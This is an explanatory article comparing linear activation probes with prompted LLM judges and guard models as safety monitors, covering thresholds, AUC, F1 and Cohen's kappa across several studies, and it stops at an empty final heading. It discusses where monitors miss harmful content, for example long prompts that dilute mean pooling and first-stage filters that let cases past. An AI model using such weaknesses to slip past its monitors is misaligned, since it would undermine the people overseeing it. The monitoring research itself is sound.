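# Linear probes and LLM judges as safety classifiers: AUC, kappa and what their disagreements show

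## What a probe and an LLM judge are, and how each reaches a safety label

A safety classifier is a program that labels text passing through an AI system as safe or unsafe. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots) use them to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, block harmful answers and pick out conversations for human review. Researchers also use safety classifiers to count how often a model misbehaves. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. An LLM judge is a general language model that is given the text itself and a written policy, and returns a verdict.

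People often apply a probe and an LLM judge to the same material, and the results can look contradictory. The probe may score nearly all the cases the judge labels unsafe above those it labels safe, which gives a high AUC (a measure of ranking). Yet the probe's yes-or-no verdicts may match the judge's only loosely, which gives a low Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance). Understanding how this can happen requires knowing what each evaluator computes and where a graded score becomes a verdict.

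### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token at each layer. For some properties, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to separate texts that have the property from texts that lack it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study the intermediate layers of neural networks, and researchers later used probes as safety monitors.

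Building a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of texts with safety labels. The first step is to choose which layers' activations to use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, and used cross-validation to select layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic joined the activations of all layers into one list and found that the probe missed more attacks when they used fewer layers.

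Next comes pooling. A text of T tokens yields T lists of activations, a₁ to a_T, and the probe has to return a single score. The simplest method takes their mean:

h = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) / T

The probe then multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias. With w for the list of weights:

z = w · h + b

s = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum z can be any number, so the sigmoid function σ converts it to a score s between 0 and 1. A z of −2 gives 0.12, 0 gives 0.5 and 2 gives 0.88. If s is above a chosen threshold τ, the probe flags the text. Training uses ordinary logistic regression to find the w and b that push s towards 1 on the examples labelled unsafe and towards 0 on the others. Although s looks like a probability, it may not be an accurate one. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 does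 not guarantee that 80% of such cases are positive.

Mean pooling has an obvious weakness, since one harmful sentence in a long document barely moves the average. Maximum pooling scores every token separately and keeps the highest score. Last-token pooling uses only a_T, because by then the model has processed the whole text. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, which determines how much each token counts:

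z = Σ α_t (w · a_t), where α_t = exp(q · a_t) / Σ_j exp(q · a_j)

Strictly speaking this is no longer a linear classifier, since the weights α depend on the activations, but researchers still call it a probe.

The best pooling rule depends on how long the texts are, and the choice can decide whether a probe works at all. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on such requests buried in very long prompts. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of them. A linear probe that used the highest value of a running average over the tokens missed under 2%, but it flagged almost 14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean-pooled probe. On the shorter conversations that McKenzie and colleagues used, mean pooling was among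 the best methods, and using only the last token consistently did poorly.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

A judge needs no labelled training examples. Someone writes a prompt that states a policy or a question, inserts the text to be classified, and asks for an answer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, asked an OpenAI model whether a passage contained violence (or harassment) and told it to answer "Yes" or "No". A judge consists of a prompt and a model. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompt templates on each of their models and found that the choice could matter a lot, especially for small models.

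The simplest way to get a verdict from an LLM judge is to let it generate an answer and parse the text. Kramár and colleagues did this with three Gemini 2.5 models, and the output was only a decision, with no score or adjustable threshold.

The other way uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns judges of reasoning, gives the formula

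p(YES) = q(YES) / (q(YES) + q(NO))

where q(YES) is the total probability of all the tokens that would spell a yes, and q(NO) the same for no. This yields a graded score like the probe's. A generated verdict throws most of that information away: a judge that always gives its more probable answer returns the same "yes" at a p(YES) of 0.51 as at 0.99. McKenzie and colleagues used a variant in which they compared the likelihoods of two whole continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, because the models often refused to answer when asked directly. Monitoring studies also use numerical ratings. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, averaged several sampled suspicion scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

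These readings can differ for the same judge and the same text. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested judges that had to pick the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. On pairs where a judge had not settled on a verdict, swapping the order of the two responses flipped 89.7% of the results when the reading was forced from the first token, against 47.5% when the judge finished its answer. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. Choosing between two responses is a different task from giving a safety verdict, so the rates may not carry over. But two studies that report "the judge's verdict" may well have measured different things.

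### Guard models

Many published comparisons test probes against guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Like a judge, a guard model takes in text and returns a verdict. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early example, has a list of harm categories in its prompt, and *Granite Guardian* (2024) turns the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" tokens into a risk score, much as described above. A guard model differs from a judge in that fine-tuning has built a particular notion of "unsafe" into its weights. Pramod and colleagues describe guard models as often tied to their own categories, and the ones they tested had no category for prompt injection, an attack in which a malicious instruction reaches the model through a web page or an email.

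The distinction between LLM judges and fine-tuned classifiers is not sharp. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a fine-tuned model that applies whatever policy a developer writes into the prompt, whereas a conventional classifier only infers the policy from labelled examples. The term "judge" is also used loosely. For example, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) counts Llama Guard 4 and two other fine-tuned models as judges.

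This distinction matters when interpreting comparisons. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested four probes against Qwen3Guard and a text classifier they had fine-tuned themselves, but they did not test a prompted judge. The text monitors detected harmful responses most accurately, but both were specialized models, so the result doesn't show how a general model with a policy in its prompt would have done.

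### What each costs

A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the monitored model already computes in order to respond. The only extra work is the weighted sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, calculates this for a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each of d numbers at each of L layers, or 2Ld operations per token. With L = 46 and d = 4,096, that is about 377,000. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues list different dimensions for the same 27B model, 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With those dimensions, the probe would take about 667,000 operations and the ratio would be about 12,000, so the probe would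 still need far less computation than the classifier.

A probe on a single layer takes even less compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token and that an 8-billion-parameter judge needs 16 billion, about a million times as many.

All these ratios assume that the activations for the exact text being scored already exist. A researcher who wants to probe an archive of old conversations must first run the host model over all of it, which removes most of the saving in computation. Some researchers deliberately give up part of that saving. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, appended a question about harmfulness to the prompt and probed the activations at its end. They put the overhead at 3% of the main model's computation, compared with an illustrative 0.1% for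 an ordinary probe. A probe also needs labelled examples before it can score anything, and a count of operations per token leaves out the work of obtaining them.

### Verdicts, errors and the threshold

To score an evaluator, one compares its verdicts with a reference label, the label that the study treats as correct. Suppose a probe screens 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are unsafe by the reference label. The results fit in a two-by-two table:

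| | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Probe does not flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of cases that are positive (unsafe by the reference label), is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the probe flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. The flag rate is the share of all cases that it flags, here 13.5%. The four quantities are tied together:

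flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

If 5% of prompts are unsafe, and a probe flags 80% of the unsafe prompts and 10% of the safe ones, it flags 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135, or 13.5%, of all prompts. More than two thirds of those flags are false alarms because there are so many more safe prompts than unsafe ones.

Raising the threshold leaves the scores and their order unchanged, but fewer prompts score above it. If the probe now flags 30 of the unsafe prompts and 19 of the safe ones, the TPR falls to 60%, the FPR to 2% and the flag rate to 4.9%. The same probe has produced a different set of verdicts, and its training doesn't determine which set is right.

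Developers set the threshold according to how serious they consider each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared classifiers on recorded attacks, requiring each to refuse no more than 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In that paper's finished system, the probe's threshold determines which traffic goes to a second classifier. About 5.5% does, and the system as a whole refuses only 0.05%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful.

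Base rates vary just as widely, usually by design. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the cases were high-stakes. In Tillman and Mossing's harassment test, 149 of 522 cases (about 29%) were positive. Both shares are far higher than the rate of misuse in live traffic.

The same table can compare the probe with the judge if the judge's verdicts replace the reference label. The off-diagonal cells then hold the cases on which the two disagree, and neither is assumed to be correct.

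### The parts a judge can play in one study

An LLM judge may label the data used to train the probe, label the data used to test it, or serve as another classifier to compare it with. One study can use language models in all three ways.

| Study | Training labels | Test labels | Language-model competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Prompted and fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models |
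| Cunningham and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++* | A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 | An LLM grader with a rubric | Fine-tuned classifiers |
| Kramár and colleagues | Mostly human experts | Mostly human experts | Prompted Gemini 2.5 models |
| Tillman and Mossing, moderation data | Human experts | Human experts | The probed model itself, prompted |

Judge-made labels are also common outside such contests. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) counts a response as harmful, in both training and testing, if a judge scored it 3 or higher. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes a corpus of 42,000 prompt-response pairs labelled by an LLM judge, which was first checked against two humans on 1,050 of the pairs.

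If a judge's verdicts are used as both training and test labels, a high score shows only that the probe has learned to reproduce them, not that the probe or the judge is right. If human labels are the reference, both the probe and the judge can be marked wrong, so a disagreement between them no longer counts automatically against the probe.

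## Ranking: what AUC measures and how probes compare with language models

An evaluator's verdicts depend on its threshold, so comparing two evaluators' verdicts partly compares their thresholds. To avoid this, researchers often compare how well the evaluators' scores rank the cases, which doesn't require a threshold. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, which many papers write as AUROC.

### The ROC curve and AUC

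Suppose a probe scores six prompts, three unsafe by the reference label and three safe. Start with a threshold above every score, so that the probe flags nothing, and lower it past one prompt at a time:

| Score of the newly flagged prompt | Reference label | TPR so far | FPR so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | unsafe | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | unsafe | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | safe | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.45 | unsafe | 1 | 1/3 |
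| 0.35 | safe | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.30 | safe | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. AUC is the area under the curve. In this example the curve's height is 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 2/3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are nine ways to pair one unsafe prompt with one safe prompt. The unsafe prompts at 0.90 and 0.70 outscore all three safe ones, and the unsafe prompt at 0.45 outscores two of them, which makes 8 pairs out of 9 in the right order. In general,

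AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

So AUC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. If we subtract 0.25 from each score above, the unsafe prompts have 0.65, 0.45 and 0.20, and the safe ones have 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The same eight pairs are in the right order, so AUC is still 8/9. But with a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged three prompts before the change and now flags only one.

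AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either. If the test set had a thousand times as many safe prompts with the same spread of scores, AUC would stay at 8/9, even though nearly all the flags would be false alarms.

### AUC and the thresholds people use

AUC is also the average TPR over every FPR from 0 to 1. In half of that range, the evaluator flags more than half of all safe texts, and nobody would run a monitor that way. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, even an FPR of 1% means 10,000 false alarms daily. Yet the part of the curve below an FPR of 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to AUC.

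Two hypothetical evaluators show how much this can matter. Evaluator A scores 80% of the positives above every negative and ranks the other 20% no better than chance. Evaluator B scores 10% of the negatives above every positive and the other 90% below every positive. Both have an AUC of 0.90. At an FPR of 1%, A catches 80% of the positives and B catches none.

For this reason many safety studies also report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, usually 1%. They set the threshold so that the evaluator flags 1% of the negatives, then count the positives it catches. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared the two measures for several probes on 12 small models, of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each probe used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a direction in the model's activations, which is a list of weights like the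 w of a linear probe. The simplest method subtracts the average activations of the harmless prompts from those of the harmful ones. Another method looks for the w that maximises a smoothed version of the pair count:

U(w) = average over all pairs of σ(w · (x₊ − x₋))

where x₊ and x₋ are the activations of a harmful and a harmless prompt. A bias term would cancel out in the subtraction, so this kind of training can improve the ranking but can't tell anyone where to put the threshold. A third method scores prompts by an angle instead of a weighted sum.

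The rivals were three guard models and one other activation-based detector, Latent Guard. There was no prompted judge.

| Method | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, trained on pairs | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Probe, difference of averages | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Probe, angle | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard model) | 0.939 | 0.304 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard model) | 0.994 | 0.932 |
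| WildGuard 7B (guard model) | 0.998 | 0.996 |

The three probes differ by only 0.02 in AUC, but the best catches 80% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR and the worst 61%. ShieldGemma's AUC of 0.939 would look respectable in most papers, but it misses about 70% of harmful prompts at that FPR. Applying a probe to a different version of a model can also lower TPR much more than AUC. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on the base version of Gemma-3 and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUC was 0.922, only 0.057 below that of the tuned model's own direction, but its TPR at 1% FPR was 0.175 instead of 0.751.

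These figures have two weaknesses. The test set has 750 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% is only seven or eight prompts, and a few odd ones can shift the threshold noticeably. Also, each prompt is labelled harmful or harmless according to the dataset it came from, so a classifier can appear to detect harm when it is detecting some other difference between the datasets. The harmful prompts in AdvBench, one of the sources, all ended in a full stop, while most of the ordinary instructions didn't. A classifier that looked only at the final punctuation had an AUC above 0.99 until Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation.

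### Probes against prompted judges

McKenzie and colleagues provide the most thorough comparison of probes with prompted judges. For their synthetic training data, GPT-4o generated pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and various tones and lengths. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in the rating. The researchers removed messages that were rated from 4 to 7 or had low-confidence ratings, which left about 8,000.

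For testing, they used six existing datasets: conversations with harmful requests, interactions with tool-using assistants, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social-media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-4o rated these in the same way. The authors also labelled a small sample by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings. They again removed ambiguous cases and balanced the classes, which left 6,461 test cases.

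The rivals were prompted judges, built on Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and classifiers that the authors fine-tuned on the same synthetic data, which are closer to guard models. An attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUC of 0.916 over the six datasets. That is about level with the language-model monitors of 8 to 12 billion parameters, whether prompted or fine-tuned. The prompted 70B model did a little better, at 0.929. (Another table in the same paper lists 0.970 for that model, so the true gap may be wider.)

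At 1% FPR, however, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The authors acknowledge that neither is good enough to block users on its own. They see the probe as a first filter, where an FPR of 20% to 40% may be tolerable because a false alarm only triggers another check.

The test was also easier than real traffic, because the researchers dropped the cases that GPT-4o rated from 4 to 7, which are the hardest for both the probe and the judges to rank. I expect every AUC in the study would be lower if those cases were included.

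GPT-4o provided all the labels, but the probe's AUC varied widely with the kind of text. It was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. On the outside datasets it ranged from 0.95 for the conversations with harmful requests to a much lower value for the mental-health posts, where the probes did worse than almost every rival and raised false alarms on short remarks such as "What's the schedule?". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset visibly improved the probe, and with more it overtook the prompted 70B model. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so their results don't show which kind of monitor would gain more.

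They also combined the two kinds of evaluator in a cascade. The probe scored every case, and the cases with scores nearest its median went on to a language model. The final score for those cases was the average of the two scores. Sending 40% of the cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the same AUC as running that model on all of them. Most combinations did better than either evaluator alone. One of these used a fine-tuned 1B model that did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But adding the probe didn't improve on the prompted 70B model's best result, and combining it with a prompted 1B Gemma model did much worse than using the probe alone.

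The rule for choosing cases depends on the test sets being balanced. If half the cases are high-stakes, the median score lies roughly where the probe is least sure. But if only one case in a thousand is high-stakes, the median case is harmless, and sending it to a language model is a waste. The authors advise against using this rule in deployment.

### Probes against dedicated classifiers

Anthropic's paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* tests how large a separate classifier must be to outperform a probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained both on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about building biological weapons. Nearly all the models compared with the probe were classifiers fine-tuned for this task, so they resemble guard models. The only prompted judge was the large model itself with a question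 appended.

The researchers considered ordinary AUC unreliable at the low FPRs that matter in production, and considered the TPR at a single FPR too noisy. So they measured the area under the curve only between FPRs of 0.1% and 10%, with FPR on a logarithmic scale so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

By this measure the two best probes fell between a classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the large model and one that costs 9%. One of the two was the probe with an appended question. The other was a running-average probe in which each new token counts for half. A plain mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier, at 0.6% of the large model's cost. Retraining just the last layer of the large model worked better than any probe and roughly matched a classifier with 25% of the cost. (The costs of the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative,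 because Anthropic kept the architecture confidential.)

Cunningham and colleagues also tested a two-stage system, in which a cheap first stage dismisses the prompts it scores as safe and the full-size classifier checks the rest. For harmless traffic the cost is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that get past the first stage. With a probe at 0.1% and an f of 5%, for instance, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the large classifier on everything. In their tests the running-average probe cut costs more than tenfold with little loss. At some settings the two stages together even did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the probe dismissed some prompts that the large one would have wrongly flagged.

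This comparison is fairer than most because the probes and the dedicated classifiers were trained on the same examples. But the attacks in the test set came from people trying to defeat other classifiers, and someone attacking the probe directly might find it easier to evade. In a two-stage system, a prompt that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

### Two results that clash

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, report a much better result for probes. They trained a linear probe on Gemma-3-27B with WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them adversarial. They compared it with three prompted judges and two guard models. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (another name for TPR):

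F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the threshold, so unlike AUC it doesn't measure ranking alone.

| Evaluator | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | probe | 0.869 |
| GPT-4o-mini | prompted judge | 0.866 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | prompted judge | 0.832 |
| o3-mini | prompted judge | 0.820 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | guard model | 0.769 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | guard model | 0.699 |

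The probe's lead over GPT-4o-mini amounts to a handful of prompts, and I would treat that as a tie.

The probe leads the guard models by a large margin. But of the six classifiers, only the probe was trained on WildGuard data, and the authors note that they didn't optimise the judges' prompt.

Oldfield and colleagues then ran the same kind of probe on other datasets. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts count as toxic, its F1 fell to 0.463. They attribute the drop mainly to different definitions of harm, because two probes that had the same training but were more complex flagged requests that ToxicChat labels as acceptable, such as one for bikini wallpapers. The low base rate probably contributed more. The linear probe caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the others. With those rates on a balanced test set, its F1 would be about 0.82.

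Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, reach the opposite conclusion about probes and guard models. They wanted to stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, so their probe scores each token as it appears. The probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer, which performed better than a linear version. They trained it on a collection of mostly Chinese-language material labeled by a guard model, Qwen3Guard. On held-out examples from that collection, the probe reproduced the guard's labels with an AUC of 0.942 and an F1 of 0.941.

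The authors then tested the probe and two versions of Qwen3Guard, one for finished answers and one for streaming, on 1,000 English examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Human labels marked half of the examples as unsafe. Both guard models had an F1 of about 0.85, while the probe had an F1 of 0.50 at its default threshold. At that threshold, 93% of the probe's flags were correct, but it caught only 35% of the unsafe answers. With a threshold chosen to suit the new data, it caught 79% with a precision of 80%, and its F1 rose to 0.795. The probe gave each answer the same score in both cases, so more than four fifths of the F1 gap to the guard models came from the threshold. The new threshold also raised the probe's FPR from about 3% to roughly 20%.

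### Does the source of the labels explain the clash?

One possible explanation is that a probe does well when the test labels come from the same source as its training labels, and badly otherwise.

| Study | Rivals | Source of test labels | Result for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Prompted judges, fine-tuned classifiers | GPT-4o, as in training | Level with 8–12B models, behind the best judge |
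| Cunningham and colleagues | Fine-tuned classifiers, one prompted judge | How the prompts were produced, plus an output classifier | Between classifiers at 2% and 9% of the large model's cost |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Prompted judges, guard models | WildGuardMix, as in training | Level with the best judge, ahead of the guards |
| Li and Xue | Guard models | Humans; a guard model in training | Behind both guards |
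| Llorente-Saguer | Guard models | The dataset each prompt came from, as in training | Behind two guards, ahead of one |

The two conflicting studies fit this explanation, but the others don't fit it well. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled everything, yet the best prompted judge still beat the probe. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, more than half of the prompts came from the same two collections as the training examples, yet two of the three guard models still beat the probes, although those two are far larger than the models the probes read.

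A better test is to keep the labeller fixed and change the texts. Li and Xue did this in their streaming experiments, where Qwen3Guard labelled the answers in every dataset. The probe's F1 fell from 0.899 on their own collection to 0.750 on unfamiliar material, the answers to BeaverTails prompts. Its re-tuned score against the human labels was no lower, at 0.795. The two BeaverTails tests used different answers and different shares of unsafe cases, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that switching to human labels caused the drop. The fall from 0.99 to 0.916 in McKenzie and colleagues' work is similar evidence, since GPT-4o provided the labels for both scores.

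The source of the labels is therefore at most part of the explanation. Oldfield and colleagues trained their probe on tens of thousands of examples from the same collection they tested it on, so both the labels and the kind of text matched the test. Li and Xue's probe had neither advantage on BeaverTails.

Thresholds also make the results harder to compare. Llama Guard 3 8B scored ten F1 points below the linear probe on WildGuard data, but its AUC in Llorente-Saguer's tests was 0.994, well above that of the probes there. It may have ranked the adversarial WildGuard prompts badly, or it may have ranked them well but used a different cutoff between safe and unsafe from the WildGuard labels. An F1 score can't distinguish the two, and Oldfield and colleagues give no AUC for Llama Guard. None of the five studies scored one probe and one prompted judge on the same texts against both a judge's labels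 and human labels, which would separate these causes.

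## Agreement: what Cohen's kappa measures and when it misleads

AUC and F1 both score an evaluator against a reference label. Often nobody has a trustworthy one, only a probe's verdicts and a judge's verdicts on the same texts, and the question is how far the two match. Agreement measures compare the verdicts directly, starting from four counts:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
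| Probe flags | a (both flag) | b (only the probe) |
| Probe does not flag | c (only the judge) | d (neither) |

Below, 60/40/40/860 means a table where the probe and the judge both flag 60 cases, the probe alone flags 40, the judge alone flags 40, and neither flags 860.

### Raw agreement and the correction for chance

Raw agreement is the share of the N cases on which the verdicts match:

Po = (a + d) / N

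Two raters can agree on a high percentage of cases without any skill. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching text, describes an observer who always answers "No" and still matches a colleague on 80% of subjects, because the colleague says "No" so often. Another observer, whose ratings are statistically independent of the colleague's, matches on 68%. The effect is even larger in safety monitoring. If a judge flags 1% of traffic, a broken probe that never flags anything agrees with it 99% of the time.

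Jacob Cohen's remedy, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), was to subtract the agreement that two unrelated evaluators would reach anyway. Let p be the probe's flag rate and j the judge's. If the verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would flag a share p × j of the cases and both would pass a share (1 − p)(1 − j). So

Pe = p × j + (1 − p)(1 − j)

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

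The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when all verdicts match, 0 when they match only as often as unrelated verdicts would, and negative when they match less often than that.

If two evaluators both flag 460 of 1,000 cases, both clear another 460, and each flag 40 that the other clears, then each flags half the cases. The agreement expected by chance is therefore Pe = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Raw agreement is 920/1,000 = 0.92, and κ = (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

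The 60/40/40/860 split again has 80 disagreements, so raw agreement is still 0.92. But each evaluator now flags only 100 cases, which makes chance agreement Pe = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 and κ = 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56.

In the 0/5/5/990 table, each evaluator flags five cases, but they never flag the same one. Raw agreement rises to 0.99. Chance agreement is 0.005² + 0.995² = 0.99005, slightly higher than raw agreement, so κ = −0.00005 / 0.00995 = −0.005, which is effectively zero.

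Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called this kind of result a paradox, and the name has stuck.

### Why rare flags lower kappa

"Paradox" is too strong a word for the 60/40/40/860 table. At least one evaluator flagged 140 cases, but both flagged only 60 of those. Most of the raw agreement comes from the 860 cases that neither flagged, and two evaluators that each flagged 10% at random would still both pass about 810. When flags are rare, kappa is close to 2a / (2a + b + c), which doesn't include d. A low kappa then means that the two sets of flags overlap poorly, which matters to anyone who plans to act on them.

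The awkward consequence is that the same two evaluators get different kappas on different material. Suppose a probe flags 92% of the cases that the judge flags and 8% of the cases that the judge passes. Raw agreement is then 0.92 on any mixture of cases, but kappa is not constant:

| Judge's flag rate | Probe's flag rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 16.4% | 0.92 | 0.65 |
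| 1% | 8.8% | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 8.1% | 0.92 | 0.02 |

We can't infer the kappa on live traffic from the kappa on a balanced test set like the one McKenzie and colleagues built. In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens include non-random sampling because it can substantially bias the estimated agreement.

Kappa depends on the balance of safe and unsafe cases, which not everyone who uses it takes into account. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 because it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". This is right in that an evaluator that labels every reply "safe" gets a kappa of 0 however rare the unsafe cases are, but it is wrong if it means that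 kappa doesn't change with the balance.

### Unequal flag rates and the ceiling

If a probe flags 135 cases and a judge flags 50, at least 85 verdicts must differ, however good the probe is. Unequal flag rates therefore put a ceiling on kappa. When the probe flags more than the judge (p > j), the best possible table has the probe flagging everything the judge flags, and the ceiling is

κ_max = 2j(1 − p) / [p(1 − j) + j(1 − p)]

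If the judge flags more cases than the probe, p and j swap places in the formula. When the judge flags 5% of cases, the maximum kappa is 0.64 if the probe flags 10%, 0.35 if it flags 20% and 0.22 if it flags 30%.

The probe from the opening section, which screened 1,000 prompts, gives a worked example if we treat the judge's verdicts as the reference labels. The probe and the judge flagged 40 prompts in common. The probe alone flagged another 95, the judge alone flagged another 10, and neither flagged the remaining 855. Raw agreement is 0.895, chance agreement (Pe) is 0.135 × 0.05 + 0.865 × 0.95 = 0.8285, and κ = 0.0665 / 0.1715 = 0.39. Because the probe flagged 135 prompts and the judge only 50, κ could not have exceeded 0.50 even if the probe had caught all 50 of the judge's cases. Changing the probe's threshold can remove the part of the shortfall caused by this difference in totals, but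 it can't by itself fix a poor ranking of the prompts.

Unequal flag rates also have an effect in the other direction, which is the other paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described. Take 60/40/40/860 again and let all 80 disagreements run one way, which gives 60/80/0/860. Raw agreement is still 0.92, but kappa goes up a little, from 0.556 to 0.563. The reason is visible in two indices from a 1993 paper by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, which Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) review in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*:

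prevalence index PI = (a − d) / N

bias index BI = (b − c) / N

Some algebra turns Cohen's chance agreement into

Pe = (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2

When one kind of agreement is much more common than the other, the table has a large prevalence index (PI), which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. A gap between the evaluators' flag rates lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. Cohen's formula accounts for this gap by using each evaluator's own rate. Scott's older measure pools the two rates, as *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) explains, and gives 0.556 for both tables.

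The rise in kappa is tiny here, but the two tables show very different kinds of disagreement. In 60/80/0/860, the probe flags everything the judge flags and 80 cases more, so the two differ only in how much they flag, and kappa is at the maximum their flag rates allow. In 60/40/40/860, the flag rates are equal, so kappa could reach 1, but each evaluator flags 40 cases that the other does not. Kappa alone would not reveal this difference, because it rounds to 0.56 for both tables.

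### Ninety-nine per cent agreement and a kappa of zero

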